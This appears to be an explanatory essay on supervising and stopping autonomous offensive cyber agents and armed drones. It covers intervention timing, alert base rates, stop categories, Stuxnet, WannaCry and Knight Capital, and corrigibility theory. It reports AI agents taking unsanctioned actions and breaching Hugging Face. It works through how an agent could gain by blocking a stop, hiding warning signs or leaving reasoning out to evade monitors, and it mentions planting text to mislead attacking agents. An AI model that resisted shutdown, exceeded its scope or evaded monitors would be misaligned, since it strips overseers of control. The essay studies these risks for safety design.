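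For some actions, no human response could be fast enough. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) describe a "governance latency gap", which opens when safe operation requires action faster than people can judge or authorise it. In their example, a defensive system may have to isolate an electrical substation within milliseconds, but approval takes minutes or longer. They conclude that people must decide beforehand what the system may do and check the records afterwards.

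That is a conceptual argument about defence, and it applies only partly to attack, since attackers can usually set their own pace. An operator whose attacking agent runs too fast to supervise has normally chosen that speed. The exceptions are mostly military, such as an attack on a missile battery that is about to move.

### The probability of an override

The timing condition gives a yes or a no for one alert. An organisation deciding whether to let an agent run needs to know how often it would succeed, and Kang and colleagues propose a measure of this. They start from an idea in the regulation of self-driving cars, the operational design domain, meaning the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. Their version for security agents lists the machines the agent may touch, the times at which it may act, the sensitivity of the data and the actions open to it. Within it, they define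 the intervention probability:

$$P_{\text{int}} = \Pr(T \le \tau)$$

Here *T* is the time a qualified person takes to override the agent, and τ is the longest time allowed. The probability varies with the time of day and with which of four states the agent is in: limited to proposing actions, allowed to take reversible actions by itself, allowed to take high-impact actions that someone has authorised in advance, or halted.

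The paper lists three sources for an estimate: logs of how quickly staff acknowledged alerts, the availability of the override channel, and signed confirmation that somebody was on call. It gives no formula for combining them, but the simplest way would be to multiply. Suppose a qualified person is on duty for 95% of the hours the agent runs, the stop control works in 98% of tests, and staff on duty override the agent in time in 80% of drills. If these are independent, the probability of a timely override is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 0.74.

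Stop-control failures and slow staff responses may well not be independent. A network failure can disable the stop control and keep the staff busy at once. Unannounced drills avoid this problem because they test everything together, but it takes many drills to estimate the success rate precisely. If staff stop the agent in time in 34 of 40 drills, the observed rate is 85%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 93%.

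An average can also hide the hours when a human is less likely to override the agent. If the override probability is 0.9 for sixteen hours and 0.45 for the eight hours of the night, the average is 0.75, which looks tolerable. An agent whose run lasts 15 hours will usually be working for some of that night. The definition of the domain can address this by restricting high-impact actions to times when enough people are watching.

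Another weakness of acknowledgement logs is that they start when an alert reaches somebody, so they leave out the time before detection and all the problems that never caused an alert. In the bank example, a log would include the 55 minutes taken by the analyst and the director, but not the 20 minutes that the agent had already spent on the supplier's machine. The limit τ therefore has to be shorter than the intervention window by at least the detection time.

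Kang and colleagues also use the measure to assign responsibility after something goes wrong:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{action outside the domain}] + \beta \cdot (1 - P_{\text{int}}) + \gamma \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{safeguards violated}]$$

The first and last terms count only if the action lay outside the agreed domain or if the required safeguards had failed. The middle term increases as an override becomes less likely, so an organisation with few staff at night would carry more of the responsibility. Policymakers would set the weights α, β and γ. The result is a guide for an investigation and does not compute damages.

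The framework's only tests so far are two hypothetical incidents, both involving defensive agents. In one, a clock error makes many legitimate logins fail, and an agent mistakes this for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. Staff hear about it only afterwards, so human oversight fails the audit. In the other, an agent mistakes an approved data migration for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers depend on. Human oversight passes because staff could override the agent within the limit. The failure was that nobody had told the agent about the migration.

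The second case shows the limit of the measure, which estimates the chance that a qualified person can intervene in time, but not whether that person will recognise when to intervene. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert about agents in a security test and advised that the test did not need to stop. Acknowledging the alert quickly would have improved the company's figures without changing the outcome.

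### How many agents one person can watch

Research on supervising robots offers a simple estimate called fan-out, the number of agents that one person can handle:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Neglect time is how long an agent can safely go without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs for each visit. If each agent can run alone for 10 minutes and a visit takes 2 minutes, the operator can visit five others before returning to the first, and so can handle six agents in total.

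Six is an upper limit, reached only if the operator never rests and switches between agents instantly. If the operator needs an extra minute to remember what each agent was doing, the formula gives 4.3, so the limit falls to four. When the night analyst spends half an hour on a real alert, working out who owns a machine, her other five agents go unwatched for three times as long as is safe.

An attacking agent's neglect time, the time it is left unattended, shouldn't exceed the shortest intervention window that might arise, minus the time needed to respond. An agent collecting public information about a company may be safe alone for an hour. Once it is moving between machines, even a minute may be too long, and with a one-minute neglect time and checks that take two minutes, the formula allows one person to supervise only one agent. A person who supervises a dozen agents during reconnaissance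 might therefore need help with eleven of them after entry. Staffing for the average workload would leave too few supervisors when the harm begins.

An operator could instead wait for alerts and ignore the agents in between. That runs into the arithmetic of rare events. Suppose 1 sequence of actions in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor flags 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million sequences, 100 are harmful and the monitor catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

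$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.0094$$

or fewer than 1 in 100. At five minutes an alert, the analyst works for nearly nine hours for each real one she finds. She would be right more than 99% of the time if she dismissed every alert unread, which is an awful thing for a job to teach. People also get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch, as vigilance research has long shown.

Catching more harmful sequences would barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. Even a monitor that caught every harmful sequence would produce about 100 false alerts for each real one. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, and a monitor set to alert that rarely would usually miss more real cases.

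A second monitor that rechecks the first one's alerts does better. If it has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, about 190 alerts remain, of which 90 are real, but 10 of the 100 harmful sequences now go undetected instead of 5. This independence is as hard to achieve as it is among reviewers at successive gates.

The reliability of an alert depends as much on how often agents take unsanctioned actions as on the monitor itself. In AISI's test of July 2026, agents took such actions in 10 of 122 runs. A monitor with the same error rates, applied to whole runs in that test, would have produced about nine real alerts for each false one. An operator should be much readier to believe an alert when the agent has a hard task, open internet access and its safeguards switched off than when it is running a routine scan.

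### OpenAI's rules for alerts

In August 2026, OpenAI announced new alert rules in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in. Before the incident, the company had focused its monitoring of written reasoning on its own coding agents and less on research tests. It now aims to cover every case in which a model has access to tools. The monitors check the agent's reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of behavior such as deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

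OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting a potential problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and the people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time, and on tools to halt tests across the company by task or by type of agent.

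The rules make the timing condition easier to meet. They limit the time spent on understanding to half an hour, because staff who are still puzzled by then should pause the activity anyway. They also nearly eliminate decision time, since the person who gets the page already has the authority to act. The shutdown tools would shorten execution time.

If a notification takes the full 30 minutes and the investigation takes another 30, an hour passes before anyone has to intervene. That would have been too slow for the bank and for Cato's test network, where the agent once had administrator rights in about 40 minutes. The incident that prompted the rules unfolded over several days, so an hour would have been fast enough. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

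That claim is plausible, but the company was judging its own system after it knew what to look for. No published record yet shows how well the rules work. A useful record would include how often the monitor paged staff, how often they paused something and how many of those pauses were unnecessary. If nearly all the pauses were unnecessary, researchers waiting for their experiments to resume would press for a less sensitive monitor. Until automatic termination works, the agent will keep running if nobody answers a page.

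### What written reasoning leaves out

These rules rely heavily on what an agent writes while it works, and that text is an incomplete signal. A model's reasoning is useful to a monitor as long as the model has no particular incentive to leave things out, but training can accidentally create one. If a developer penalises a model both for taking shortcuts and for mentioning them in its reasoning, the model can escape the penalty by taking a shortcut and not writing about it.

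If developers penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, a monitor that reads only the reasoning can record an improvement when the model's behaviour has not improved. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised avoids this, but it doesn't guarantee that the text contains everything that influenced the model.

Science News' *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* reports research suggesting that an AI monitor can become less reliable when the monitored AI's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. In AISI's tests of new models, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make it possible to monitor agents and found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

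If an agent's written reasoning includes a plan to enter a machine outside the agreed scope, the operator has a strong reason to stop it. Reasoning with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that the agent is acting safely. Suppose an agent states its intention in 60% of harmful sequences, and the monitor recognises 80% of those. The monitor will then catch 48% of the harmful sequences, no matter how well it did in trials where the agent always wrote down its plans.

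Monitoring also has to use signals that don't depend on the agent's own account. According to AISI's *Incident Report* on its July test, general security monitoring caught the agents by their network traffic, and staff had ended every run within an hour of the alert, but by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for three days.

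## Stop orders and automatic limits

In the bank example, the security firm finished shutting down its agent at 3:15 a.m. This ended the agent's process, the running program that issues the commands, but parts of the intrusion remained. Anyone with the password the agent had found could still have logged in to the payroll supplier's machine, and a copy of the staff records was still on one of the firm's servers.

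### What a stop has to reach

Killing the agent's process is usually quick, because it runs on computers the operator controls. Revoking its credentials is harder, because a password or access key works for whoever holds it, whether or not the agent is still running, and only the organisation that issued it can cancel it. The agent may also have copied itself or started sub-agents, possibly on rented servers, and these can keep running after it stops. Nobody has a list of what to shut down unless the surrounding software records each one as it starts. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI needed days to shut everything down.

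Stopping an agent also means dealing with any access it has already gained, such as an account it created on the target, and any payload it has placed, meaning software that runs there without further instructions. If the target's owner agreed to the test, the firm can log back in and remove both. The payroll supplier never agreed, so logging back in to remove them would be a second unauthorised entry. The firm has to phone the supplier, hand over a list of everything the agent did and let the supplier handle the cleanup.

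How much survives the process depends on the stage:

| Stage | What may keep working after the process ends | What a safe state requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scans that other servers or sub-agents are running | Ending those scans |
| Entry | An open connection and a valid password | Closing the connection and having the owner change the password |
| Gaining privileges | Administrator accounts, and any protection the agent switched off | Removing the accounts and switching the protection back on |
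| Spread | Copies and scheduled programs on other machines | Finding and removing every one of them |
| Theft or damage | A transfer or deletion that the target's own computer is carrying out | Ending it, tracing every copy of the data and restoring what is missing |

Killing the agent's process during reconnaissance stops the operation almost completely, but doing so after the spread stage may achieve very little. It can make matters worse if the only list of the machines the agent had entered was in its working memory, which is another reason to keep the log somewhere else.

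### Pausing, stopping, recalling and cleaning up

People use "stop" for several different orders. A pause holds the agent where it is so that it can resume. A stop, in the narrow sense, ends the operation and leaves everything in place. A recall brings back something the operator has sent out, such as a drone in flight or a sub-agent on another server. Clean-up removes what the operation left behind and repairs what it changed.

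*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) presents a security framework for AI assistants in which an operator can pause, resume or stop each agent separately. The framework also keeps a buffer of actions that it can roll back, which by default may use up to half of the computer's memory. A rollback can restore a setting that the agent changed, as long as the change is still in the buffer.

Attackers have issued clean-up orders too. Shortly after researchers discovered Flame, malware that had targeted Iran, its controllers sent a command meant to remove all traces of it, according to SecurityWeek's *After Stuxnet Dies, Iran's State Media Calls It Failure*. Such a clean-up mostly helps the attacker, because it destroys evidence victims need to work out what happened. A lawful operator should remove its access but keep the records.

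### Stop categories from industry

Engineers who build factory machines settled long ago what "stop" should mean for them. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robots. They carry over to agents and drones fairly well:

| Category | Machine | Cyber agent | Armed drone |
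|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill the process and cut its network connection | Cut the motor |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop, then cut the power | Block new actions, finish or undo the current one, close connections, cancel credentials, then kill the process | Break off, make the warhead safe, land in a chosen place, then switch off |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled stop and leave the power on | Hold all commands, but keep the agent and its access ready | Circle at a distance with the warhead still usable |

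A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, is often not the safest option. A heavy machine keeps moving for a while without power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of its area until it stops. Similarly, if the target's computer is halfway through a deletion, the deletion can continue after the agent is shut down. A drone that loses its motor comes down with its warhead still on board.

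A Category 1 stop is usually better if there is time for it and something trustworthy carries it out. An agent that has gone wrong is a poor choice for this cleanup, because it would have to run more commands. Separate software should shut down the operation by following a fixed list of steps, and cut the agent off completely if this takes longer than, say, a minute.

*Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, states that category 2 may not be used for a shutdown in the event of danger. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to pause an agent first and investigate afterwards, because a pause is a category 2 stop. The paused agent still has its passwords and open connections, and it is harmless only while the pause works. Pausing is still a sensible response to an alert that is probably false. But the pause should have a time limit, after which the software moves to a category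 1 stop, and an operator who can already see the agent doing harm should skip the pause.

A drone's safe state changes with the stage but stays within reach until the last few seconds before impact, while a cyber agent's becomes gradually harder to reach from entry onwards. Before launch, the drone is safe if it stays in its launcher. On the way to the target and during the search, it can return or come down in an empty area. In the final dive it can only turn away, and after impact no safe state remains.

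### The wave-off

Loitering munitions are armed drones that circle over an area and then dive into a target. Some, including AeroVironment's Switchblade, have a wave-off function, which lets the operator call off an attack so that the munition flies on and can attack again. The operator can therefore still stop an attack after launch, until some point in the dive.

How late in the dive an operator can still call off the attack depends on a few delays. Suppose a munition dives at 50 metres a second and is 150 metres from the target when a child walks into view. That leaves three seconds before impact. The video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes a second and a half to notice the child and press the button, and the command takes another 0.2 seconds to arrive. By then the munition has flown 110 metres and has 40 metres left to turn away. Had the child appeared when the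 munition was 100 metres from the target, the command would have arrived after the explosion. A second and a half is also rather quick for someone who has just decided to attack and expects to see a hit.

The wave-off needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam and which hills or buildings can block as the munition descends. It also needs the operator's full attention, and someone with three munitions diving at once can't watch three video feeds closely enough to notice a child in one of them.

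A successful wave-off gives the operator another chance to decide, but the munition is still in the air with a live warhead and a limited battery, so its designers also have to provide a safe way to end the flight. If it cannot land safely, they have to choose between destroying it over an empty place and letting it crash with the warhead disarmed.

### Stops that need no operator

A preset condition can halt an operation while the operator is asleep, cut off or too slow. The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) built to sabotage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Stuxnet followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent, but it spread without a human choosing each step. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues explain in *Stuxnet 0.5*, a study of the earliest known version, that the worm had to work on networks without internet access,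 so its makers designed it to need little outside control.

Stuxnet's developers built limits into the worm. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, the later versions would not infect a machine after 24 June 2012, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection, and the worm looked for a specific industrial control system before tampering with anything. It had still infected about 100,000 computers by the end of September 2010, some 40% of them outside Iran.

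**Expiry dates** limit how long an operation can last, but Stuxnet's came too late to contain it. The later versions began infecting computers in June 2009 and were set to expire three years later. A security company reported the worm after one year. Eric Byres, an engineer at a security firm, told TechNewsWorld that Stuxnet was "pretty much dead as a spreading worm" a month after its discovery, because antivirus products could by then detect it. If he is right, almost nothing was left to stop when the expiry date arrived two years later.

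The date did not remove the worm from infected machines either. In Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012), Liam O Murchu, who had helped analyse the worm, explained that its code would still run after the date but no longer copy itself to USB sticks. Byres called the worm "more like neutered, rather than dead", since any sabotage already under way in a plant's controllers would continue.

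Operators can also replace an expiry date. The earliest known version of Stuxnet was due to stop infecting machines on 4 July 2009. On 22 June, its makers compiled a successor that had more ways of spreading and was set to expire three years later. Extending an operation like this is reasonable if somebody first examines what it has done so far, but no public evidence shows whether anyone did so in this case.

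**Limits on area or targets** restrict drones to a geographical area and cyber agents to a list of permitted machines. Stuxnet's check of the control system limited its sabotage in this way, but nothing comparable limited its spread, and the worm reached computers in more than 155 countries.

**Action budgets** cap the number of commands, machines, bytes or dollars an agent may use. The cap has to apply to the whole operation. Suppose a worm allows each copy to infect three machines, and each of those machines produces one new copy. The tenth round alone infects

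$$3^{10} = 59{,}049$$

machines, although no copy has exceeded its budget. Limiting the number of rounds to three would limit the total to 3 + 9 + 27 = 39. (Stuxnet had several other ways of spreading, so its real numbers followed no such formula.) Agents that run on the operator's own servers can all draw on one shared counter, which is simpler and stricter. A shared budget of 5,000 actions would have halted the agent that took some 17,600 actions in 2026 before it was a third of the way through.

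**Lost-contact rules** halt the agent if it hears nothing from its operator for a set time. Such a rule would have made Stuxnet useless, because its target network was cut off from the internet. For other operations, the rule involves the same trade-off as consent at an approval gate, since an enemy can halt the operation by cutting the link. Stuxnet had no such rule, and its makers eventually lost their link when defenders redirected the internet addresses it used to receive instructions. This protected victims from new orders, but it also closed the makers' normal way of sending a recall, even though the worm contained a routine for uninstalling itself.

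**Renewed permission** requires a person to confirm at intervals that the agent may continue, and the agent halts if no one does, much as a train stops when the driver releases a handle that must be held down. Like an approval gate, it requires human consent, but after a period of time instead of before a particular action. It stops the agent when the link still works but the operator has left, which lost-contact rules would miss.

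The renewal interval is a compromise between avoiding false stops and limiting how long the agent can run unsupervised. On a fifteen-hour run, renewing every 15 minutes takes about 60 confirmations. If the operator accidentally misses 1% of them, independently, the chance of at least one false stop is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%. Hourly renewals reduce it to 14%, but the agent could keep running for almost an hour after its operator collapsed. Sixty confirmations can also cause approval fatigue, so the screen should show what the agent has done since the last renewal.

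### WannaCry and stops from outside

In May 2017 a worm called WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers around the world, including many in British hospitals, and demanded payment to unlock them. On each machine, the worm first tried to contact a web domain, and it shut down if it got a response. The domain was unregistered until a British security researcher found its name in the code and registered it, intending to track the infections. The domain then began to respond, and most of the spread stopped within hours.

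The researcher had not known that registering the domain would stop the worm from spreading. Registering it did nothing for machines whose files the worm had already locked, so their owners needed backups. Computers that could not reach the domain, for example because of how their network filtered web traffic, remained exposed.

WannaCry had a stop mechanism that anyone could trigger by registering a domain name. That was lucky for the victims, but a lawful operator would not want the target or an enemy to be able to stop an operation. Stop orders therefore need some proof of who sent them. This proof can be weaker than the proof required for an attack order, because a false stop is usually less harmful than a false start, and an operator in a hurry may not have the right key available.

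Other stops also come from outside the operation, such as the automatic removal of a malicious package in one of the 2026 incidents. *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (Heckel, 2024) found that defenders could disrupt attacking AI agents by planting text on decoy machines for the agents to read. That finding was for 2024 models, and developers have since worked to make models harder to mislead in this way, so a victim should not rely on it.

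### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock market. Its staff were in much the same position as the operator of an offensive agent that works faster than anyone can follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later described in detail what the staff saw and did.

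The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server sent orders continuously, without counting those the market had already filled. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a related error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. In about 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

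Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as the market opened but could not explain them. The account where the shares were piling up also held positions from other sources, and the monitoring screen lagged and did not display the limits. The system went on trading while the technology team searched for the cause. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, and the fault then appeared on those as well.

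Knight's staff could have disconnected the system without understanding the fault, but the firm had no procedure for halting it. The SEC concluded that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. Each minute spent searching for the fault cost about $10 million, averaged over the 45 minutes.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account, which could have helped, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. The unwanted positions eventually came to about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million within the first second.

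Halting the software stopped Knight from adding to the positions it had never meant to take, but the firm still held billions of dollars' worth of them. Its loss came from those positions, which were expensive to get rid of.

### What a wrong stop costs

Knight's staff should obviously have stopped earlier, but most alarms are not like that one. Let *p* be the probability that an operation really is going wrong, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent, and *C* the cost of stopping a sound operation. Stopping is worthwhile on average if

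$$pH > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+H}$$

Suppose abandoning the bank's test would waste $5,000 of work, and a stop in time would prevent $200,000 of harm. Abandoning the test is then worthwhile only if the probability of real trouble is above 2.4%. If only about 1 alert in 100 is real, abandoning the test at every alert would cost more than it saved. A ten-minute pause that costs $100 is worthwhile at any probability above 0.05%, so the operator can pause at every alert. Reducing the cost of a pause may therefore do as much good as making the alarm more accurate.

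The formula leaves out what false stops do to people. After enough of them, operators hesitate, and managers raise the threshold or disconnect the limit. In war, a false stop can also get people killed, for instance if soldiers advance believing that a drone has destroyed the gun in front of them.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems of its own. Suppose the bank's agent switches off the alarm on a server to test something else and is stopped before switching it back on. The bank is now less protected than before the test. Designers can deal with this by grouping such steps, so that the software either completes the whole group or undoes it. Banks already handle transfers this way, so that money never leaves one account without arriving in the other. Grouping doesn't work for steps that can't be undone, so these should come last in any group.

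### Can a preset limit carry human judgement?

Some operations run too fast for anyone to judge each step. One view is that people can exercise their judgement beforehand, by setting limits that the system enforces at its own speed. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, believes this happened with Stuxnet. In an interview quoted by Lawfare, he said it was clear to him that lawyers had gone over the worm and given it a "Time to Live", and that it got loose by mistake. He was inferring this, and others have read the evidence differently. Symantec suggested that the attackers may have accepted infections elsewhere to reach the target, while a commentary on ABC News (2011) supposed that the designers had taken the limits less seriously than the attack. If the designers were careless, Stuxnet's spread is weak evidence about whether a careful limit can work.

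In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that commanders' authority should be built into autonomous military systems as a condition enforced by a mechanism outside the AI model. Low-stakes, reversible actions would go ahead without approval, and high-stakes ones would need consent within a set time. Oktenli rejects slowing autonomous systems to human speed because an adversary would not do the same. But waiting for consent would still slow the system at the high-stakes steps. His proposal therefore combines preset limits with approval gates, which probably makes it better.

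Opponents of relying on limits reply that judgement matters most in situations nobody foresaw. A commander can put a barracks on the list of permitted targets, but the list won't show that families took shelter there last night. Oktenli himself points out that a control that checks single steps can miss a harmful sequence.

Knight Capital is good evidence for preset limits. Nobody there foresaw the faulty server, but a working limit on the firm's total position would have stopped any fault that made the position too large, whether or not anyone had predicted it. Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It then added protections against that particular error, which didn't help with the faulty server the following August.

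The evidence from Stuxnet is mixed. Its makers' decision about what to sabotage seems to have held for years, since no other plant is known to have suffered the same damage, even though the worm reached so many computers. The stop date they fixed in 2009 suited a worm that stayed secret, and it became a poor choice once the worm was discovered in 2010. WannaCry is weak evidence for either side. A preset check halted the worm faster than people could have reached the infected machines, but the person who triggered the check did so by accident.

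Wave-offs, in which an operator calls off an attack already under way, support the case against relying on automatic limits alone. A child who walks into view breaks no limit on area, time or target, so only a person watching can call off the attack. But if she appears in the last two seconds, the operator will be too late. Only an earlier decision not to attack in a place where people might walk past could have saved her.

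How long a limit stays sensible depends on how quickly the situation changes. A security firm can reasonably set limits in the evening for a fifteen-hour test on a closed practice network, where little will change overnight. A commander who finds a market street empty at dawn should not let a drone operate there at noon under limits based on that check.

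## Whether an agent has reason to accept being stopped

The stop mechanisms described so far act on an agent from outside, and they work best if the agent does not obstruct them. Stuxnet could not plan around its expiry date, but an agent that chooses its own steps can try to plan around a stop, so it matters whether its goal gives it a reason to.

### How a goal can be enough

Suppose the bank's agent scores one point if it finishes its test and nothing if it doesn't. It would finish nine times out of ten if left alone, but there is a one-in-five chance that the operator stops it first. Its expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and blocking the stop would raise that to 0.9. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring option would block the stop if it could, unless the score penalized blocking.

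An agent can have reason to resist being stopped without any wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes its co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The LessWrong post *a pedagogical guide to corrigibility* likewise stresses that results about shutdown follow from ordinary expected-utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever has the best average outcome. The same reasoning can also favour shutdown. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) points out that if shutdown scores zero, an agent that expects a negative score does better by switching itself off.

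Language models don't look up a score while they work, so the argument identifies an incentive but doesn't predict what a particular model will do. Training can still instill that incentive by rewarding whatever behaviour happened to finish the task.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch enabled. In their game between a robot and a human, the robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. Or it can defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow or stop it.

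The robot aims to benefit the human, but it doesn't know whether the action would help or harm her. The bank's agent in the example above had no such doubt, because it assumed its score was the right objective.

If the human judges perfectly, she allows every good action and stops every bad one. Writing *U* for the value of the action to her, the robot compares

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

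The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the better of acting and switching off. Deferring is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The human's answer gives the robot information it didn't have, and in this game the information is free. (In a real operation it may not be, for instance if the target is about to move.)

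Now let the human make mistakes. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once yields 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields

$$0.9 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.1 \times 20 \times e = 9 - 11e$$

If the human never errs, the expected value of deferring to her is 9. It falls below 7, the expected value of bypassing her, once her error rate *e* exceeds 2/11, or about 0.18. An operator who is wrong one time in four therefore gives the robot a reason to bypass her, even though its only aim is to serve her.

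Her two kinds of mistake have very different effects. Let *s* be the rate at which she stops good actions and *f* the rate at which she allows bad ones. Deferring then wins if

$$9s + 2f < 2$$

An operator who approves everything has *s* = 0 and *f* = 1, so deferring is worth the same as acting. The robot has no reason to avoid her, but she isn't protecting anyone. An operator who never allows a bad action but stops more than about 22% of the good ones gives the robot a reason to avoid her. Complaints about false stops usually come from staff, but here false stops also weaken the robot's reason to cooperate.

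The limit on human error also depends on how sure the robot is. If it puts the probability of a good outcome at 0.99 instead of 0.9, deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain will defer only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. But an agent that is confident and wrong would treat a competent operator as equally unfit to stop it.

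Their own model of human error favors deferring more than a fixed rate does, because it makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. With one plausible setting of that model, the human would stop the +10 action about 12% of the time but allow the −20 action only about 2% of the time, and deferring would still be worth 7.9. These error rates seem optimistic for an intrusion, where an operator may approve a disastrous step because the request left out what made it disastrous. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions typically unrealistic and shows that, for any pattern of beliefs and errors, the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

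Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making an agent more unsure strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful. They also found that the loss is steeper when the agent has more actions to choose from, and an agent running an intrusion has a great many. Designers therefore can't fix the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible.

### Where the argument for deferring breaks down

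In the game, the robot can learn more about what the human wants only from her answer. The paper acknowledges that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. An agent that has already read the contract, the client's emails and the operator's past decisions may expect to learn little from one more answer.

The human may also know less than the agent. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) analyzes cases where the players don't see everything. Suppose the bank's agent has found a document showing that an unfamiliar server belongs to the bank, but the operator sees only an unfamiliar address. She sensibly refuses to let the agent continue. If the agent wanted the best for her and couldn't show her the document, it would serve her better by going ahead. But an agent that had misread the document would reason the same way,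 and the operator can't tell the two apart.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) raised a deeper objection before the game was proposed. It describes a hypothetical in which programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent is uncertain and would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist a shutdown meant to stop it drugging people. Its uncertainty covers the questions its designers left open, but their mistake was in how they told it to answer them.

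I find no way round this within the game, which assumes that the robot's aim really is the human's good.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive the people who try. It repairs broken safety controls, or at least reports them. It also preserves people's ability to stop it as it creates new agents, which matters a great deal when an intrusion runs through sub-agents on several servers.

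An agent can be rewarded for shutting down when told to, but the right amount is hard to set. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and the operator stops it half the time. If a stop is worth 4, the agent averages 7. It could get 9 by hiding the warning signs from the operator, if that prevents the stop and takes effort worth 1 point. If a stop is worth 14, the agent averages 12, but it could get 13 by using the same effort to provoke one. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, and warn that an agent with too much to gain from a stop might deliberately cause harm to bring one about.

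At exactly 10, the agent gains nothing from either trick. Researchers call this utility indifference. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three aims for it: the agent should not try to prevent a stop, should not try to cause one, and should have an incentive to keep the stop control working. Balancing the scores achieves the first two but not the third. If repairing a broken stop control takes any time or resources, an agent that gains nothing from the control will leave it broken.

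Penalties for deception have a different weakness. According to Soares and colleagues, such penalties give the agent a reason to search for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. The researchers would prefer an agent that never searches for them. None of the schemes in their paper met all of their requirements.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down. If such an agent escaped control and could shut itself down, it would do so and cause no further harm. The paper argues that the risk of the agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. The risk looks more serious for an offensive agent, which could quickly get an operator to stop it by doing something alarming on somebody else's network. Shutting down halfway through an intrusion may also leave systems in an unsafe state.

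### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can become biased by being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Suppose fetching earns 10 points, sorting earns 6 and an interrupted trip earns nothing. Fetching then averages 5 points, less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Another robot might learn to disable its stop button.

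Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. In their scheme, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's chosen action with another, such as standing still. Whether this distorts what the agent learns depends on the learning method.

They compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the reward to expect from taking action *a* in situation *s*, and after every step moves that estimate towards a target:

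$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

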